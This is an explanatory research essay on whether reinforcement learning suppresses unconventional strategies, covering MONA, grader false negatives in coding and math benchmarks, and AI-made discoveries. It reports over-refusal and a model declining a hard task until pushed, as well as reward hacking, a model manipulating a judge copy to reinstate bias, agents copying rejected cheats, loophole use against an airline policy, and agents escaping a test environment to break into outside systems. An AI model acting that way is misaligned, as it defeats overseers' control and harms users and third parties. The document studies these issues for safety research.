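An agent trained with MONA can take actions its overseer wouldn't. If the approval for an action is the score an expert would get after it, the agent provably earns at least as much reward as the expert. If approval is based on perfect play, it finds the best policy. The agent can therefore adopt an unusual action if the overseer recognises its value on seeing it, but will miss one that helps only through later steps the overseer wouldn't think of.

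David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, discussed this trade-off on the podcast AXRP (2025). He conceded that some exceptionally good Go moves would be out of reach, but expected systems trained with MONA to play well above the human level, because people are much better at judging ideas than at inventing them. For example, he often approves of research proposals he wouldn't have thought of himself. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that some openings invented by Go programs look wrong at first but make sense to people who follow them about ten moves ahead. An overseer with time to explore might therefore approve many of them.

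Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea, but DeepMind had not run the experiment. It would test the performance lost by using MONA more directly than any published experiment. In the published experiments, the researchers designed the tasks around a cheat and did not include a good strategy that the overseer would fail to understand.

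Developers can recover some of the lost strategies by basing approval on more information about outcomes, but this also lets cheats back in. In the most cautious version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, they judge how useful the action will be if the system carries on by itself. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score, leading the overseers to approve the cheat. If overseers wait for the real outcome and reward that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

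Farquhar and colleagues tested a compromise in the loan task. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as approval instead of asking for an opinion about the summary. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Training on approval without outcomes has the opposite weakness, because a system can learn to please the judge and neglect the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing model that earned reward both for its final result and for a judge's score at each turn. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The model kept gathering evidence and often delivered no edit. It ran out of room in 44.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent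 when only the final result earned reward.

The remedy there was to reduce the judge's weight during training until only the result mattered. On three types of task, the model then did about as well as one trained on results alone, and on a fourth it improved by 0.141 points instead of 0.050. This is nearly the reverse of MONA's advice, but it makes sense where developers can trust the final score, and MONA is meant for tasks where they can't.

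Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They judged that developers could still detect and correct most cheats before they did serious harm, so the extra safety didn't justify losing good strategies. They expected this trade-off to change as systems became more capable and their tasks harder to grade.

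### Penalties that spread to harmless behaviour

If penalising one behaviour also discourages similar behaviour, it may prevent new cheats before anyone discovers them, but it may also discourage harmless behaviour. The clearest measurements of this come from safety training that teaches language models to refuse dangerous requests.

*XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that share words or phrasing with harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused more than a third of them outright with its standard instructions. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions that sounded like the ones in its safety training, which could happen even if no grader had rejected an answer about Python processes.

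Lopsided rewards can cause the same problem even when a model interprets the request correctly. Suppose that answering a harmless request scores 1, answering a harmful one scores -9, and refusing scores 0. If the model can't distinguish the two with certainty, refusing scores higher on average whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent. The model would then refuse a group of such requests even if four in five were harmless. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text exploited lopsided rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous inputs too often.

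The same arithmetic applies to methods that look like cheats. A program that stores a table of precomputed values may be using a standard way to save time, but a grader could mistake it for one that cheats by storing the expected answers to its tests. If the penalty for cheating is nine times the reward for success, a model scores better on average by avoiding any method that the grader has more than a 10 percent chance of mistaking for a cheat. Training could therefore remove the table of precomputed values even if the grader would usually have accepted it.

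Refusals are only indirect evidence about such losses, because a model that refuses some questions may still have the same range of methods for the ones it answers. None of the cheating experiments described here counted legitimate unusual solutions before and after a penalty. Osei counted deliveries and cover-ups, and Farquhar and colleagues measured cheating and performance.

A program can list every valid solution to a puzzle like Countdown, so researchers could count how many of them a model still finds after training. They could train one copy of the model with a loophole in the checker and a penalty for using it, train another with the loophole closed, and compare the counts.

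## Audits of graders that mark valid solutions wrong

When a grader marks a working method wrong, training against failure makes that method less likely. In the earlier worked example, consistently making this mistake cut an unusual method's share of answers from 2 percent to below 1 percent. The harm in practice depends on how often graders reject solutions that work. Researchers call these rejections false negatives and measure their rate by auditing graders, usually by rechecking rejected solutions in a more reliable way.

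A grader's overall rate of rejecting working solutions limits how often it can wrongly reject any one method, but only loosely for rare methods. If a grader rejects 2 percent of all working solutions, a method used in half of them can be wrongly rejected at most 4 percent of the time, but a method used in only 2 percent of them could be rejected every time.

### Why unusual solutions fail more often

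People often build a grader from one known solution. To make a coding task, benchmark designers commonly take a bug that a programmer has already fixed and reuse the tests that came with the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. A working fix that takes a different approach may therefore fail because it lacks a function with the expected name.

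A mathematics checker usually compares only the final answer with a reference answer, but the method can affect the form of that answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of an angle that can be written as 0.5π or 90°. A model that works in degrees could lose its reward for a correct answer if the reference answer is in radians. They found that checkers did well when answers closely matched the reference's format and notably worse when answers were more varied or took rare forms.

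### The airline loophole

It can be hard to say whether a rejected solution was valid, as in τ2-bench, a test of customer service agents from the company Sierra. In its airline section, a model deals with a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy, which forbids changes to basic economy flights. The test's designers expected the model to refuse any request for such a change.

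Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the rule against changing basic economy flights. The policy also stated that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", so a customer could pay to upgrade to a cabin that allowed changes and then change the flight. The grader marked this as a failure.

Anthropic, which developed the model, published two accounts of the case in November 2025. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it was marked as failing because the designers had not anticipated it. The post concedes that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

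Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a longer report on the model's abilities and safety, is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and as a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also reports a second loophole: the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. The model seemed to act out of sympathy for the customers. When one customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

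In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sides with the model unless its instructions tell it to follow the spirit of the rules. He adds that human agents have done the same for him. But Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 judged in the airline's favor, so any of them might also have marked the solution wrong if used as the grader.

The correct grade depends on why the airline made its rule, which the policy didn't state. If the airline wanted customers to pay more for flexibility, a customer who buys the upgrade and keeps it has done that. According to the system card, the model sometimes considered moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards, which would defeat that purpose. A grader that accepts only refusals marks both approaches as the same failure.

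Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline test, which changed the scores considerably:

| | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The correction also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the 17.7-point gain for Opus 4.5 includes more than the effect of the loopholes. Opus 4.1 gained 14.9 points, and Anthropic reports the loopholes only for Opus 4.5, so much of the improvement probably came from the other fixes. Still, the original test had hidden a ten-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

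This was a test, not a training task, so the failing marks did not remove any strategies from the model. Anthropic found it could stop the behaviour without retraining, by stating in the policy that the aim was to prevent any route to a modification. An airline that dislikes the strategy can therefore rule it out for its own agents. Penalising it in training might also have made the model less likely to look for useful combinations of permitted steps in other tasks.

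### Tests that reject working code

The best-known audit of coding tests examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model receives a bug description and the program's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Three experts had already screened each task in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a closer look at 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

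- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow. They required details of the implementation that a correct fix didn't need.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide. They checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which state what kind of data each variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. A fix that used any other name failed before the tests could check whether it worked. In another task, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function but the tests covered three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

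Only the narrow tests penalise a model for solving the problem in an unexpected way. They affected about 49 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 10 percent. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests were most likely, so the figure of 59.4 percent can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, and the true share is higher if the unaudited tasks also contain faults.

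Some models passed narrow tests by reproducing the original fix from memory. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added it. Training on a task like this would reward a model for reproducing the known solution and penalise it for devising another.

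OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 percent. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an independent auditor who checked the whole set reports that ambiguity or narrow tests made 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names from the original fix.

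OpenAI's higher figures also include tests that accept incomplete fixes, so they aren't rates of false rejection. A model can also pass some of the tasks labeled "broken". The best model passed 80.3 percent of the tasks and failed about 144, so it passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agent review had found broken.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines rejected fixes from the 30 best published entries to SWE-bench Verified. Each task has tests for the requested change and regression tests, which check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. On tasks where a reviewing model had flagged the tests as too strict, 90 percent of the failed fixes failed only the tests for the requested change, compared with 51 percent on tasks where no reviewer had flagged a problem. This is what one would expect if many of the rejected fixes worked, but a fix can also fail to solve the problem without breaking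 anything else.

Coding tests accept bad solutions too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one of them, 28.5 percent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks had a wrong fix that passed the tests. Developers can add tests to catch such fixes, but the extra tests may reject good ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a project called SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks, then found that in 53 of them, new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the original fix. The team revised or removed those tests. In the study with the 28.5 percent figure, a language model wrote repaired tests, and 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected even the original fix.

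### Checkers that reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used mathematics checkers on answers from four training datasets, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected an average of 14 percent of the correct answers, and more than 40 percent on a set of general science questions. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems whose answers were more complicated.

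*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That is a share of rejections, whereas the 14 percent figure is a share of correct answers, so the two are compatible. Suppose a checker rejects all wrong answers and 14 percent of correct ones. If a model gives 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, the checker makes 398 rejections, of which 98, or 25 percent, are mistakes. If the model improves to 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, 126 of the 226 rejections, or 56 percent, are mistakes. As a model improves, a larger share of the answers that training penalises is correct, even if the checker gets no worse.

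Most of these grading mistakes have little to do with strategy. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted 53.8 to 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. In one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and a full stop at the end alone sometimes made a correct answer fail. A model can learn to leave out the full stop without changing how it solves problems.

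In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common marker for displayed formulas, the models stopped using the marker and then became about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker.

In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models improved at arithmetic, though more slowly. Egashira and colleagues class these errors as delaying learning, because accuracy recovers. But the Qwen model recovered by no longer answering in English, which was a valid way to answer, and its accuracy alone wouldn't have shown this.

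A model can avoid a false rejection in this way only if it can change the rejected feature and still solve the problem. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving. The same would happen if only one method can solve a problem and the grader always rejects that method.

A checker that rejects only some of an unusual method's correct answers could also make that method much rarer. Suppose two methods always give correct answers, but the checker rejects 5 percent of the ordinary method's answers and 40 percent of the unusual one's, perhaps because the unusual method produces decimals instead of fractions. The average rewards then differ by 0.35. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of ordinary to unusual answers by about 33, unless the model learns to convert its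 decimals to fractions.

Random mistakes have no such effect, because they lower the average reward of both methods equally. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed at 30 percent. We can infer little from the Qwen result about a grader that repeatedly fails the same unusual method.

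### Retraining with a corrected checker

Xu and colleagues measured how much false rejections hurt performance by training models with and without a correction. The correction, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks every answer the ordinary checker rejects. They trained two Qwen models on 5,000 mathematics questions for which the ordinary checker had rejected correct answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model then solved. One test has 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, and the other three are standard.

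| | Ordinary checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B: hard-to-check answers** | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B: average of the standard tests** | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B: hard-to-check answers** | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B: average of the standard tests** | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Over all four tests, the correction raised the first model's average from 51.8 to 54.5 and the second's from 57.2 to 60.0. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from the hard-to-check questions. The standard tests may understate the benefit because Xu and colleagues graded them with the ordinary checker, which could still reject correct answers in unexpected forms. But the choice of training questions probably made the correction look more valuable than it would be on an ordinary dataset.

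Huang and colleagues had similar results with a different dataset. When a language model rechecked the rejected answers, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, and training took about a quarter longer. In general science, where the ordinary checker accepted only 47 percent of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. In a case from Gupta and Joshi's review, a checker far more accurate than the standard one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

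A more lenient checker can also introduce new loopholes. Huang and colleagues trained one of their checking models further, which made it better at recognising correct answers in a fixed set. But during reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to fool the checker, and its own accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent, barely higher than with the ordinary checker. In separate tests, garbled text or empty characters could fool checkers of this kind.

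These experiments measured accuracy and did not count the methods the models used. False rejections lowered accuracy by a few points on average, and by more on questions with unusual answers. The experiments can't show whether correcting the checker brought back any unconventional strategies, since the models may only have learned to write their answers in more forms.

### Benchmarks and private training tasks

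The audits cover public benchmarks and open-source checkers, while the leading laboratories train on private tasks, so the audits' error rates can't be assumed to apply to those tasks. A laboratory may write better tests than SWE-bench's, which the original programmers never meant for grading AI systems. It may also write worse ones, because it probably needs many more tasks than a benchmark does and can't have six engineers review each one. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how grading errors affect training on agentic tasks such as repairing large programs, so even the damage from known faults in coding tests remains unmeasured.

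Developers can avoid many false rejections by training only on problems with easily checked answers, but the model can then do worse on problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on easily checked questions from another dataset. It solved 53.0 percent of the hard-to-check test questions, compared with 58.6 percent after training on harder-to-check questions with the faulty checker. The two training sets differed in other ways too, so ease of checking may not explain the whole gap.

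A developer can estimate the error rate on its own tasks by rechecking a sample of rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10 percent of rejections to a small language model during training. An average error rate could still obscure large differences between problems. In another study they review, a grader without reference answers rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of those to the hardest quarter, where a new method would often be most useful. Most audits also recheck only solutions that existing models have written, so they provide little evidence of how a grader would treat a method that no model has tried.

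## Reports from working systems

Working AI systems sometimes try methods that nobody had considered. Developers, users and outside experts have described many such cases, often in systems trained far more heavily than the small models in most of the experiments above. These reports show some of the unconventional strategies that remain after training, but few include a comparison that would show which ones training removed.

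### The fusion controller

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in place, and researchers hope to use such machines to produce energy by nuclear fusion. Degrave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, where physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers. Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the project, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists were in awe when the network first kept the plasma stable for two seconds, because they had thought it impossible.

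The network had stabilised the plasma with coils meant for another purpose. According to Riedmiller, a human designer would never have done this, because they would have known that it put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. The network had no information about the strain, and its reward did not reflect it. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but objected to it because they feared that it would eventually break the machine.

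More training with the same reward would only have reinforced the strategy, because every attempt that kept the plasma stable counted as a success. The team could have added a penalty for strain, but they would have had to estimate the strain and decide how much it mattered. Instead, they stopped the controller from using the coils, and the retrained controller still kept the plasma under control.

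Removing an action is more reliable than penalising it, because the controller can't rediscover the forbidden method. It is also cruder, since the new controller could not use those coils even in ways that would have caused little strain. The restriction did little harm here because another method worked. The physicists' objection was also sound, unlike the first reactions to Move 37, because the physicists knew something about the machine that was missing from the reward.

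### A new route to faster matrix multiplication

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about n^2.81 steps are enough, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that the lowest possible exponent was 2. In October and November 2026, OpenAI published proofs by an internal model that this exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

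For decades, researchers had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by refining one technique, the laser method. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described a new record as the furthest that approach could go, and theorists had already proved that even broad generalisations of it could not lower the exponent below about 2.31. OpenAI's model instead started from polynomial multiplication and used a theory Strassen published in 1988.

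Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised a central trick from OpenAI's proof and used it to construct an explicit algorithm. Suppose you have to multiply one polynomial, A, by eleven others, P₁ to P₁₁. Instead of doing eleven multiplications, multiply A by the ten differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. Then multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, and add everything up. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving:

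A·P₁ − z¹⁰·A·P₁₁

If the polynomials are short enough, these two products involve different powers of z, so you can read off A·P₁ and use the differences to work out the other ten products. The gap between the two also has room for part of a twelfth product. The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which would cancel the saving without that twelfth product.

Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns the result into a method for multiplying matrices. With c multiplications in place of ten, it reaches any exponent above:

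(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10, this is about 2.367, already below the old record. As c grows, it approaches 9/4.

Most of the proof's ingredients were decades old, and the cancelling sum is school algebra. The model's starting point was unconventional, but people could follow the proof once they had seen it, and within weeks several mathematicians had found their own proofs of the upper bound or strengthened it. Shpilka (2026) was among those who explained the result to other specialists, in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

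The November proof that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4 surprised Aaronson more. He had not expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster algorithm would let one keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, eventually below a separately proved minimum size.

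Most specialists would have bet against this answer, so a grader built from their expectations would have marked it wrong. OpenAI had the result checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Like the win condition in Go, this check is exact and doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

### New combinations of known tools

Another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model proved that it can grow at least as fast as n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. According to *A Discovery by Accident?*, an essay on the result, the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the power can be about 1.014, and the proof drew on three existing bodies of mathematical work.

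In its own announcement, OpenAI says that the proof applies "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory" to an elementary question in geometry, and quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Other mathematicians, including Sawin and Thomas Bloom, have since used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Bloom said that this surprised him because he had already thought about that problem quite a bit.

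Anthropic's attack on HAWK departed less from earlier work. HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but they had not established whether an attacker could find one. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

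A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes the attack as an extension of well-known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had apparently applied those tools more thoroughly than anyone else. The strategy was unconventional in the sense that the experts who reviewed HAWK had not found it, but it was not one that experts would have rejected on sight.

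Two copies of the model investigated the key idea behind the attack. The first dismissed it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work and eventually convinced the first. If Anthropic had run only the first copy, it might have concluded that the model could not find the attack.

### A model that said the task was impossible

Anthropic's second project shows that a model can fail to look for a method it could find. The company asked Claude to improve the best attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds. At first Claude would not engage with the problem, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" because AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind.

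A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to call for novel ideas, and found better attacks on a six-round version. When the researcher asked it to attack seven rounds, Claude looked for simple attacks and then proposed switching to another cipher. The researcher told it to keep going, and three days later it found an idea that made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to use.

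In the Countdown experiments, asking a model for a different method barely helped, and the hints that worked contained part of a solution. In this case, the researcher knew no part of the solution and was not an expert in cryptography. Encouraging the model was enough, although it also had far more time to search and wrote about a billion tokens in total.

Anthropic's account doesn't explain where the model's reluctance came from. Training could have taught the model to avoid tasks it usually fails. The model could also have absorbed the view, common in the research literature and mostly correct, that AES is extremely hard to attack. Either way, someone who had stopped after the first few runs would have reported that the model had no such strategy.

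### How many attempts a discovery took

Developers have published little about how they trained these models. Anthropic reports that each attack cost roughly $100,000 and that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours, but does not say which stages of training made the model capable of it. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper credits only "OpenAI" and that an unnamed internal model did the work.

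The amount of searching also varied. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Erdős result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down.

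Many attempts can make up for a large drop in how often a model produces an idea. Suppose the idea needed to solve a problem appeared in one attempt in 1,000 before training and in one in 10,000 afterwards. If 10,000 agents each made one independent attempt, the trained model would have a 63 percent chance of finding the idea. On a hundred such problems, it would find the idea for about 63, while the model before training would have found it for nearly all of them. The public would read about the 63 discoveries but would have no way of knowing about the 37 that the trained model missed.

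Training can also make discoveries more common even as the model tries the ideas behind them less often. To solve a problem, a model has to try a promising idea and then carry it out without a mistake. The figures below are invented, but they change in the same directions as in the Countdown experiments, where the model tried neglected openings less often but became better at completing them.

| | Tries the idea | Carries it out successfully | Solves the problem |
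|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 1% | 1% | 1 attempt in 10,000 |
| **After training** | 0.2% | 50% | 1 attempt in 1,000 |
| **If training had not made the idea rarer** | 1% | 50% | 1 attempt in 200 |

The model would be missing four-fifths of the discoveries it could have made, but an observer might conclude that training had suppressed nothing, because the model would still be making ten times as many discoveries as before. The mathematical results of 2026 are equally compatible with a loss of this size and with no loss.

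It can also be hard to tell where a method came from. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning on the Erdős problem, so outsiders can't see which ideas the model tried and dropped. In the Navier-Stokes case, Scientific American reports an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI took up the proof after learning that he and a colleague were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies all the allegations about the proof's origins.

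### Cheats that survive training

Developers try to train cheating out of their models, so measuring how often models still cheat helps show how completely training can remove a strategy. The most systematic public figures come from the security company Gray Swan. Its researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

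The table gives some results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
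| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent of runs, a model has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred similar tasks. The gap between the models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But Gray Swan tested only finished models, so its results can't separate the effect of penalties from the effects of size, data or other training.

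The companies with the lowest cheating rates also announced the mathematical and cryptographic discoveries described above. This suggests that a developer can suppress cheating without losing every unexpected method. The evidence is weak, because Gray Swan did not test the internal models behind OpenAI's proofs, and nobody has published how often those models cheat.

Other tests have found much more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful attempts. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by a US standards agency found it in only 0.3 percent of logs. Some of this difference is probably due to how hard the auditors looked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that people and language models can both be unreliable at spotting cheats, and so plants cheats that a program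 can detect.

Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and some of the remaining cheating shifted to a different method. This shift resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, although the researchers changed the instructions, not the models.

A model that rarely uses a strategy in one setting may also use it freely in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94 percent when they could see that a grader had accepted the cheat, and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. As with the neglected openings in Countdown, the agents could still use the strategy, and seeing an example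 was enough to make them use it again.

Showing an agent a rejected cheat doesn't change the agent's network, whereas training it against that cheat does. But the result matters for developers who let agents read one another's failed attempts, because an agent can learn how to cheat from the record of a rejected cheat.

### Incidents outside the test

InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

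This strategy defeated the purpose of the test. It also took many steps, so whatever training these agents had received against cheating had not removed their ability to plan and carry out such a cheat.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safer way to study such behaviour. A language model simulated the whole test environment, so none of the attacks was real. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers switched off safeguards designed to block these attacks to measure what the model would attempt without them.

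Two months later, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have reduced the problem in between, but the institute tested attacks during a simulated hacking exercise, while Gray Swan tested shortcuts in ordinary work. Neither result shows how the newer model would behave in the institute's test.

### Which cases become public

People publish unconventional strategies because the strategies are impressive or alarming. Dharna and colleagues set out to collect surprising behaviour, and researchers supplied 16 of the 26 anecdotes first-hand. The collection leaves out most cases in which researchers staged a situation to see whether a model would misbehave, so it is good evidence that surprising strategies arise without staging. But it doesn't include the many training runs in which nothing surprising happened.

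User reports have the same limitation. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking. The site describes the complaints as reports, not verified events. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint, so the collection can't provide a rate. Users are also unlikely to complain that an agent solved a problem in the usual way when a stranger way would have worked better.

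Discoveries have to be checkable before anyone announces them. Anthropic could verify the HAWK attack by running it. Claude found the main idea of the AES attack within days, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The cryptographer who assessed both attacks warns that models are even better at producing plausible but misleading results than at producing real ones. Published successes therefore come mostly from fields such as mathematics, where a proof checker or a working program can show that a strange method works. They are little evidence about medicine or essay-writing, where a good but unfamiliar answer might never be tested fairly.

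Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the 9/4 paper also contained the solution to a problem about testing whether the items in a list are all different. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the solution, which two outside mathematicians spotted after publication. If experts can overlook a correct result in a published proof, they are even less likely to notice a method that a model has stopped using.

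Several confirmed discoveries now disprove the claim that training removes every unconventional strategy that works. To measure how many it removes, if any, researchers would need to give the same problems to a model before and after reinforcement learning, allow the same number of attempts, and publish the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have the earlier versions of their models and the records of their unsuccessful searches, so they could make this comparison more easily than anyone else.
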